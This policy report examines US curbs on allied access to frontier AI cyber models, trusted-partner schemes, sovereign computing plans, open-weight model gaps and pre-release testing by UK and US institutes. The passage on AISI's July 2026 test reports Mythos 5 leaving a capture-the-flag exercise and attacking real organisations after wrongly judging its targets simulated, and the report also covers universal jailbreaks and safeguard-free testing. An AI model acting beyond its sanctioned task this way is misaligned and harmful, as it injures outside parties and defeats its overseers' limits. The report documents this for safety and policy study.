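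The day before the summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said a similar shutdown could happen to anyone who relied too heavily on certain models. According to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), he believed nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify". An exemption would not solve the problem of overreliance, because Canada would still depend on the same few models.

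The White House neither accepted nor rejected the scheme in public. An official said the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and would keep addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model. The leaders issued a joint statement on other aspects of frontier AI but did not agree on a declaration about access, according to dpa's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron said he expected progress in the coming weeks.

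Most of what the public knows about the proposal comes from anonymous diplomats, who described a conversation about a possible scheme. The summit produced no list of partners, no criteria and no deadline for a decision.

### What a scheme would have to settle

The choice between countries and companies affects almost everything else. No government published a design, but the two versions would probably work like this:

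| Question | Country-based scheme | Company-based scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Organisations in an approved country | Individual organisations that pass a check |
| Who vets them? | Mostly their own government | The AI company, US officials or both |
| Who sets the permitted uses? | The two governments, in an agreement | The AI company or US officials, in a contract or licence |
| Who checks security? | National authorities, against a common standard | The AI company or US officials, user by user |
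| Whom does a withdrawal affect? | Possibly every user in the country | One organisation |

Vetting by an allied government saves US officials work, but they have to trust that government's judgement. Under a company-based scheme, US officials can judge each user themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule combined both methods for chips, with country tiers and separate approval for individual companies.

The permitted uses would be hard to define. Scanning your own code for flaws is clearly defensive, but a penetration test, in which a security team attacks its own network to find weaknesses, requires the model to do what a criminal would ask of it. ENISA had a different purpose, which was to examine the model itself. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program approves organisations for specific defensive tasks, and a trusted-partner scheme could do the same. The provider would then need a way to detect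 when a partner went beyond its approved task.

A partner that uses a hosted model never holds the weights, so it mainly has to protect its accounts and the model's answers. A sensible minimum would be a short list of named users, strong login checks and a record of every session. The scheme would also need a rule on employees' nationality. A European company with staff from 40 countries couldn't easily join a scheme that cleared only citizens of the company's home country.

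The US government would want to withdraw access immediately if a partner leaked something. Partners would want notice and a reason, having seen Anthropic switch off two models on the day an order arrived. One compromise would be to allow immediate suspension for a security breach but require notice if access is withdrawn because of a change in policy.

### A power-grid operator's application

Suppose an Austrian company that runs high-voltage power lines wants to use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its substation control software. Austria is in the EU, but it isn't in the G7 or on the Financial Times' list of countries with Glasswing members.

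Under a country-based scheme, the operator would first have to find out whether Austria qualifies. A scheme limited to G7 countries would exclude Austria unless the United States accepted the EU as a partner. If the EU were accepted, an Austrian authority would check the operator's security and nominate it, and Anthropic would open an account. The next Austrian operator could follow quickly. But the United States would be relying on security checks in up to 27 member states, and a trade dispute with the EU could end the operator's access even if it had followed every rule.

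Under a company-based scheme, the operator would apply directly. It would name the engineers who would use the model, show how it stores the results and accept monitoring. US officials could approve it without trusting the rest of Austria, and they could close its account without affecting anyone else. However, a medium-sized utility has little influence in Washington if its application stalls. Neighbouring operators would also have to apply separately, and because continental Europe's power grids are connected, a failure at an operator still waiting for approval could spread to one that already had the model.

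The operator might get more help through its software vendor. Utilities usually buy their control software and may not have the source code, so they can scan only part of what they run. A vendor with access to the model can scan the whole product and send the fix to every customer, wherever they are. This is a good reason to admit vendors first, as Glasswing partly did. The operator would still need the model, or a similar one, to check its own network settings and any software it wrote itself.

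Vetting users one by one doesn't scale well. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At Glasswing's early pace of about 150 new members in two months, admitting even 100,000 would take more than a century. Individual applications could work for a scheme limited to the most critical operators, but a much larger one would need allied governments to do most of the vetting, or safeguards good enough for a public release.

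### How the US partner list works

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for every country at once on 30 June, much as the officials in City AM's report had predicted. This removed the most urgent reason for a trusted-partner scheme, since anyone could use Fable 5 again. But Mythos 5 stayed limited to selected organisations, and in July the US government reportedly took over selecting them.

Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun dictating which companies and other organisations could use the newest models (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had previously chosen the members of its Glasswing programme, and OpenAI those of a similar programme called Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that both membership lists would now need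 government approval. CNBC's source expected the White House to grant it through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities.

A White House official denied that the government provides "approvals for AI releases" and said companies participate voluntarily. That doesn't fully contradict CNBC's sources, because a government can leave a company free to release a model and still decide who gets it first.

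Reports on the executive order and the unpublished framework that followed in August give a partial picture of the procedure:

1. The developer and the government discuss whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides, and the tests behind the decision may be classified, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).
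2. Government evaluators get the model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against insider threats.
3. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits employees' access and logs who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).
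4. Trusted partners then receive the model before the general public. The order has developers and officials choose them together, but if CNBC's sources are right, the government has the final say.

By September, companies were eager to join but unsure how. Membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. Much of the confusion came from secrecy. Officials had presented the framework to invited companies in August but published neither the capability thresholds nor the list of partners. A hospital group or bank that wanted to join had no public criteria to meet, and it was hard to know whom to ask because several offices were involved in the review.

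The arrangement also favoured companies that were already on good terms with officials. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, open-source developers were largely absent from the August preview, and a coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication. The administration could reasonably argue for keeping some tests secret, since publishing its capability thresholds would show adversaries what US agencies worry about, but that doesn't explain why applicants can't read the conditions for membership.

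Foreign applicants knew even less. In August, Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify. By late September, no public document had given a foreign government or company formal status as a trusted partner. The US may have made private arrangements, but allies that haven't seen the terms can't hold the US to them.

### Access without formal status

ENISA did eventually get Mythos 5. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that the agency had access and was testing the model (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA got it about three months after selected partners and did not get the newer version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI had already given the agency GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, *Anthropic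 gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026).

Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention the trusted-partner scheme. If US officials approve Glasswing's members, they must at least have allowed ENISA's access. The EU got much of what it had asked for in the spring by negotiating with a company, but it has no known guarantee from the US government that ENISA will keep the model or receive the next one.

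ENISA's access also does little to help the Austrian grid operator. The agency can study the model and warn European companies about its capabilities, but ENISA doesn't run their networks or own their code. An operator would still need its own approval or a supplier in the programme.

Even close allies with long experience of testing AI models had no guaranteed access. In late September, the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

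### Cyber-defence, leaks and dependence

The main argument for foreign access is that countries share software, so a flaw that a Korean or German company finds in a widely used program also affects American systems. Delay matters because attackers will get similar tools. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. By that estimate, ENISA's three-month wait used up between a quarter and a half of the time Europe had to prepare. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, The Next Web reported. That result suggests Anthropic's estimate was plausible, though one benchmark doesn't prove equal hacking skill.

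However, more access doesn't automatically make software safer. According to Anthropic, the slow part of the work is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws. If a hundred more organisations scan the same program, its maintainers may mostly receive duplicate reports. The case for access is therefore much stronger for vendors and operators that can repair the flaws they find than for a ministry that wants the model because a neighbouring country has it.

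Each new partner also creates another way for access or sensitive information to leak. A thief could steal a partner's login or its list of unrepaired flaws, and a grid operator's list would show an attacker where to start. Anthropic can watch 200 vetted organisations fairly closely, but a programme with hundreds of thousands would begin to resemble a public release and would need similar safeguards.

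The risk of leaks partly supports the US official's view that an exemption for an ally would be illogical. A British exemption would have been hard to police for Fable 5, because anyone could sign up with a false identity. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic approved each organisation before it got access. A partner's nationality also indicates little about how well it protects its passwords, so a careless American hospital could be a greater risk than a careful Dutch telecoms company.

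Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. The London think tank is also wary of the Évian proposal, because a scheme limited to certain countries would increase fears of a security gap between members and non-members. Al Majalla sees a similar division among US allies, with Washington granting some broad access and others very little. A scheme based on companies rather than countries would reduce these divisions, since a well-protected operator in an unlisted country could still apply.

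Allies would need US permission under every version of the scheme. How much this matters depends on what they use the model for. If the Austrian operator scans its software once and repairs the flaws, the repairs remain after it loses access, but if it relies on the model every day to detect intruders, a sudden shutdown leaves it exposed. For one-time scans, allies can accept access that Washington may withdraw at any time, but for daily monitoring they need notice or a substitute.

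The United States has its own reasons to offer notice. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that abruptly cutting off foreign access to America's best models showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the AI exports programme (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Foreign customers have less reason to build on American AI if they may lose it without warning. A written promise of notice, with an exception for security breaches, would reassure them with little risk to US security.

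## How governments prepare for losing access to US models

A government that worries about losing access to American AI can pay for data centres at home, fund domestic developers, run open-weight models on machines it controls, or ask its suppliers for contracts that limit the disruption from a shutdown. Most large economies are doing several of these. The options differ most in how soon they would help. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model today, but Europe's largest planned data centres probably won't open until 2028.

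Europe's main plans predate the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The European Commission proposed a package of laws and strategies on 3 June, nine days before the US order. Ursula von der Leyen said in the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) that "we cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology behind hospitals and power grids.

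### The EU's gigafactories

In 2025 the European Commission proposed AI gigafactories big enough to train frontier models, and the EU is now seeking bidders for up to seven of them. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, making it about four times as powerful as the largest data centres now running in the EU. The Commission expects the programme to cost about €30 billion, with €10 billion from EU and national budgets and the rest from private investors.

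Consortia of companies, public bodies and investors will build and run the sites. The EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC, and 18 member states will buy computing time from them, which gives each consortium a large customer from the start. The 18 include Germany, France, Spain and Poland, but not the Netherlands, Belgium or Austria. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* sets out the terms for two sizes of project:

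| | Smaller sites (lot 1) | Larger sites (lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per project, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |
| Final number of chips, compared with Europe's most powerful AI factory | At least 3 times | At least 4 times |
| Current deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

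The first phase provides €1 billion of EU money (4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million), about what Stan describes as committed so far. The two phases total €5 billion, which national governments are supposed to match. Most of the public money has to come from the EU budget that starts in 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

The programme is already running late. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that in October, having received no bids, the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids alone meant little. The later extensions are more worrying. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states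 needed until February to finish their budget procedures for the smaller sites. Bidders for the larger sites also got more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). These bidders include a Spanish group made up of the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, Telefónica and others.

The Commission still plans to choose winners in early 2027. Each site has up to 18 months after signing its contract to start operating, so a site that signs in spring 2027 could open as late as autumn 2028. It would reach full size only in the second phase.

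Who runs the sites also matters, since an American operator would have to obey a US order wherever its site was. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium that a non-European cloud company dominates.

### The proposed laws on cloud services and chips

Three non-EU companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission warns that a unilateral decision abroad could interrupt services in Europe.

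The proposed act would simplify the building of data centres, with the aim of tripling EU capacity in five to seven years. It would also grade the cloud services that public bodies buy. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes four levels:

1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider can demonstrate independence from non-EU countries.
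3. The service also meets criteria for EU ownership, control and staff.
4. The whole supply chain is transparent and under control, with no interference from outside the EU.

A level 1 service would not have helped anyone in June, because the owner of an American model running in Frankfurt can still switch it off. Protection against a foreign shutdown requires at least level 2. Each member state would assess what level each public service needs, so the act's effect would depend heavily on how cautious those assessments are.

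Parliament and the member states had not adopted the act as of 18 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), which also reports that critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider the act discriminatory. Others think it is too weak. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) predicts that the act will preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information-security risk.

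The package's second bill, Chips Act 2.0, would support advanced chip design and manufacturing in Europe and limit permit procedures to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). The Commission mentions an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) describes these as mostly mobilisation targets, or totals the Commission hopes to attract from all sources.

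### National programmes and domestic developers

Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion over five years for domestic AI computing. Up to C$1 billion is for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for commercial data centres and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. The first large award, of up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses. Cohere arranged to use capacity in an Ontario data centre run by CoreWeave, so a US company is still in charge of the machines.

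In January 2025 the British government promised to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol, opened that July with 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a twentieth of the number planned for one European gigafactory. The government also created a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to back British companies.

South Korea has made the most direct attempt to produce its own models. In August 2025 it chose five teams for a competition with a budget of about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million), planning to narrow them to two by 2027. In January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, whose entry reused a component of Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. The government wanted Korean teams to train their models from scratch. This rule makes the winners more independent, but it also prevents them from catching up more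 cheaply by reusing parts of existing models.

France is home to Mistral, the leading AI developer outside the United States and China. According to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), the Paris company released the trillion-parameter model in October 2026 and pitched it to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). A single gigafactory would have 25 times as many chips. At the Évian summit, Macron promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down, according to Newsday (2026).

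### What a contract can protect

Contracts are the cheapest of the four options but protect against the least, because a US supplier has to obey a US order whatever it has promised its customers. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. That is about as much as a supplier can offer, but a lawsuit takes months, and the promise covered Microsoft's cloud services, not other companies' AI models.

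Customers can more realistically ask for notice, refunds and help moving their data and software elsewhere. EU law already has rules on switching between cloud providers. The proposed cloud act would encourage public bodies to use several clouds or vendors, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Using several vendors helps if one fails or if Washington restricts only one, as it did in June. A hospital that splits its work between Anthropic and OpenAI is still exposed to a wider US order, so its second model should come from a non-American company or be an open-weight model that it has already tested on its own tasks.

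### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best public US models on general tests, and further behind on hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the general gap with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, had 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323.

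| What the tests measured | Open-weight models | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available | 4 months on average |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai | 6–7 months |
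| Cyber capabilities, August 2026 (AISI) | Best available | 4–7 months |

Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score in June. By this measure, a European company can now download a model with about the same general ability as the one it lost access to for 18 days. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis judge that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

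These averages probably overstate how good the fallback is. Raschka compared only publicly available models, which leaves out those that US companies keep to themselves or share with selected partners. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. On another Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

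The general gap is not clearly closing either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in the first months of 2026. In May, Epoch AI compared that four-month gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap in cyber capabilities matters most here, because Washington restricted the Anthropic models over their hacking skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI found a gap of four to seven months, close to Epoch AI's finding. A model that far behind can still be useful. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same skill to identify urgent fixes.

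A country that wants to avoid both American and Chinese models has a weaker fallback. Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). That was the best score from outside the United States and China, but it was lower than those of open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Large 4 did best on a cyber test.

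Running one of these models takes serious hardware, though far less than training it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. If each parameter takes one byte, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory:

2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 20 chips

Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would cut this to about ten chips, with some loss of accuracy. Either setup would need extra memory to process requests. A bank or power-grid operator could afford that. A government that wanted to replace American AI for millions of users would need thousands of copies running at once, and therefore large data centres.

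A downloaded model also doesn't improve on its own. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, or Beijing's proposed export controls slowed them down, users could keep the models they had but would fall further behind each month.

### Why the programmes still need American chips

The Canadian, British, South Korean and French projects all use Nvidia chips. The Commission signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm for the gigafactories, following up on the EU–US trade deal. The call allows hardware from Europe or any like-minded country, but no European company sells a chip that can compete with Nvidia's for training frontier models.

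Designing an AI chip in Europe wouldn't be enough to escape US control. The designer would probably need TSMC to make it, and the US foreign direct product rule covers TSMC's advanced chips. The rule would also cover chips from a new European factory unless the factory could do without American equipment. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are an alternative, but the US government warned in May 2025 that using them could violate US export rules.

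Owning American chips is still much safer than renting an American model. If the United States stopped chip sales to Europe, owners of installed chips would have several years to find replacements. The gigafactories would therefore protect existing services well, but Europe could still fall behind on the next generation of models.

### Can the G7 have independence and cooperation?

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, argues that G7 members intend to pursue both sovereignty and cooperation and do not accept that they must trade one for the other. Bitter, of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, leaves open whether they can keep doing both. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, France's PROQCIMA, one of the programmes Bitter cites, develops quantum computers, which can't replace a hosted language model.

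The argument for doing both is that it strengthens a country's bargaining position. A country with no substitute has to accept whatever terms Washington offers. If its companies can switch to another model, American suppliers could lose sales, which gives them a reason to lobby for reliable access. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the leaders in Évian that the G7 should produce both the most capable AI and "the second most capable AI", so that democracies would have an alternative that isn't Chinese.

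That pressure works better on American companies than on American security officials. An open-weight model three months behind is a credible replacement for office work and much programming. Open-weight models are about six months behind at finding software flaws, however, and ENISA waited only about three months for access to Mythos 5, so negotiating was probably faster than waiting for an equally capable open-weight model.

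Independence is also expensive if every country pursues it separately. Training a frontier model takes many chips working together, but EuroHPC expects to spread its sites over at least seven member states, because it is easier to win political support for that than for one very large site. Joint purchasing by 18 governments limits duplication inside the EU. Britain, Canada and South Korea run their own programmes, but they could specialise, or agree to sell one another computing time in an emergency, without giving up domestic control of their most sensitive systems.

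Publishing strong models can undermine allied export controls, while spending on computing capacity doesn't as long as the operators check who rents it. If France funds an open-weight model that is good at hacking, a Russian intelligence officer can download it as easily as a Polish hospital can, and users can remove its safeguards. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before publishing Large 4's weights, which gives officials a chance to object before the release.

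Governments could reduce this conflict by funding closed models for the most dangerous cyber work and open-weight models for everything else. An allied government with its own closed model would have to decide which foreigners to trust with it, as Washington does now. It would also have something to offer the United States in exchange for access to American models.

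## Sharing unreleased models with foreign government testers

Britain already offers the United States skilled testing in return for early access to American models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked with the strongest systems since November 2023, often before their release. This access depends on the goodwill of the companies that build the models and, as became clear in September 2026, on the US government's consent.

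### Testing a model and using it

A power company that gets Mythos 5 wants to repair its own software, while a government tester wants to know what the model can do and how easily someone could get around its safeguards. Testing therefore takes far fewer people than repairing software. A small team at one institute can test the model in days or weeks, and the developer can close the team's accounts afterwards.

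Testers often need a more dangerous version of the model than customers get. If a model refuses to write attack code, the tester learns that its safeguards worked, but not how good the code would have been. Developers therefore give some testers versions with the safeguards switched off.

Like ENISA's access to Mythos 5, AISI's testing access does little by itself to protect domestic companies, because AISI can't share the model with them.

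### How AISI gets a model and what it reports

The arrangement starts with an agreement between a company and the British government. According to AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere have signed memorandums of understanding committing them to work with AISI, and Google DeepMind has a research partnership covering shared data and joint publications. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's partnerships with the British and American testers. OpenAI's memorandum states that it is voluntary and not legally binding, so the company could withhold a model without breaking any law.

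The company then gives AISI's staff access to the model, usually in hosted form. The other help it provides varies. When AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and a version of the model that would answer almost any request. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the monitoring systems that decide what to block, which outsiders with ordinary accounts could not see.

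Testers report their findings to the company privately so that it can fix weaknesses before attackers learn of them. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports during the 2025 work. The US government's testers found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products, CyberScoop reported. Used together, these could have let an attacker take over the computer that ChatGPT's agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

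AISI can't block a release, so a company can see a worrying test result and still launch the model. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

The public sees only part of this work. AISI and its US counterpart published detailed results for two models they tested together before release in late 2024, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In the US team's tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best older model in the comparison solved 35%.

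AISI also pools two years of test results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, but the time they needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly. The pooled results are less useful to a hospital choosing between two products, because they don't show which one is easier to misuse.

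AISI has also disclosed a failure in its own July 2026 test of Mythos 5, a capture-the-flag challenge in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model's cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

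AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Testing without safeguards can therefore harm people outside the test, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

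### The US testing centre

The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's work as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the new agreements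 cover tests before and after release, and that the centre renegotiated earlier ones to follow the commerce secretary's directives.

The centre gets only $10 million a year for its work, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and funding.

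The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That seems true of its assessments of individual models, which Congress began asking about in August, but the centre still publishes guidance on methods. The Commerce Department lists a new draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, with comments open until February 2027.

British and American testers still work together closely, and their most useful recent project for export policy was a joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI reported that the testers concluded K3 trailed the leading US models. K3 had done well on a general benchmark, but this cyber test gave officials a better idea of whether US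 controls on AI hacking capabilities still withheld anything.

### The international network and its joint tests

Britain and the United States belong to a network with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has run three joint tests, all on models that developers had already released.

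American, British and Singaporean experts led the first test, in time for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on its use of several languages, and on whether it invented facts that weren't in a text it had been given. They wanted to find out whether different institutes would get comparable results. Small differences in how the institutes set up a test affected the scores.

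Singapore led the second joint test in early 2025, with every member except the United States taking part. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering ten languages including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, and used them to test two open-weight models. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People and an AI system graded the answers. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the AI grader was not reliable enough to use without human checks. This matters to a Kenyan regulator because a model that passes an American safety test in English may still give harmful answers in Kiswahili.

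The same nine members tested AI agents in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The members focused on how to run such tests and did not try to rank the models.

In late 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI describes the change as a commitment to rigorous, evidence-based methods. It also fits the political climate, because Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The narrower purpose probably makes it easier for Washington to remain a member. One of CAISI's official tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and comparing measurements doesn't conflict with that task. The network has since published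 a list of key practices and open questions, and its members met again in Seoul in July 2026.

Institutes get access to unreleased models through agreements with individual companies, and membership doesn't entitle them to it. Britain has by far the most experience with pre-release access outside the United States. The other members depend heavily on what the British and American testers choose to share.

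### The White House request

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had not given the institute a model before release. According to Anthropic's announcement, only a set of US organisations could use the model, and the company was working with the US government to admit others, including foreign partners.

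The danger of the model doesn't fully explain the decision, because that same week AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as "critical" for cyber capability.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Stan, a senior official explained that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that the developers were American companies. The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's work on Astra could be consistent with that policy if US testers had finished testing it first, but nobody has said publicly whether they had.

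*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. AISI could still test a launched model through an ordinary account, but it would have lost the chance to report problems before customers could use the model.

Within three weeks, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that AISI would keep its early access and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

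Much of the story rests on unnamed officials:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch | Anthropic's announcement |
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 | Acknowledged by AISI's director, Henry de Zoete |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | An unnamed US official told Politico, and an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
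| The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request | Politico's unnamed sources |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico's interpretation; Anthropic declined to comment |
| The United States dropped the request | The Telegraph's report |
| AISI will keep its early access | Narayan, on the record |

No text of the request is public, and neither is any written promise not to repeat it.

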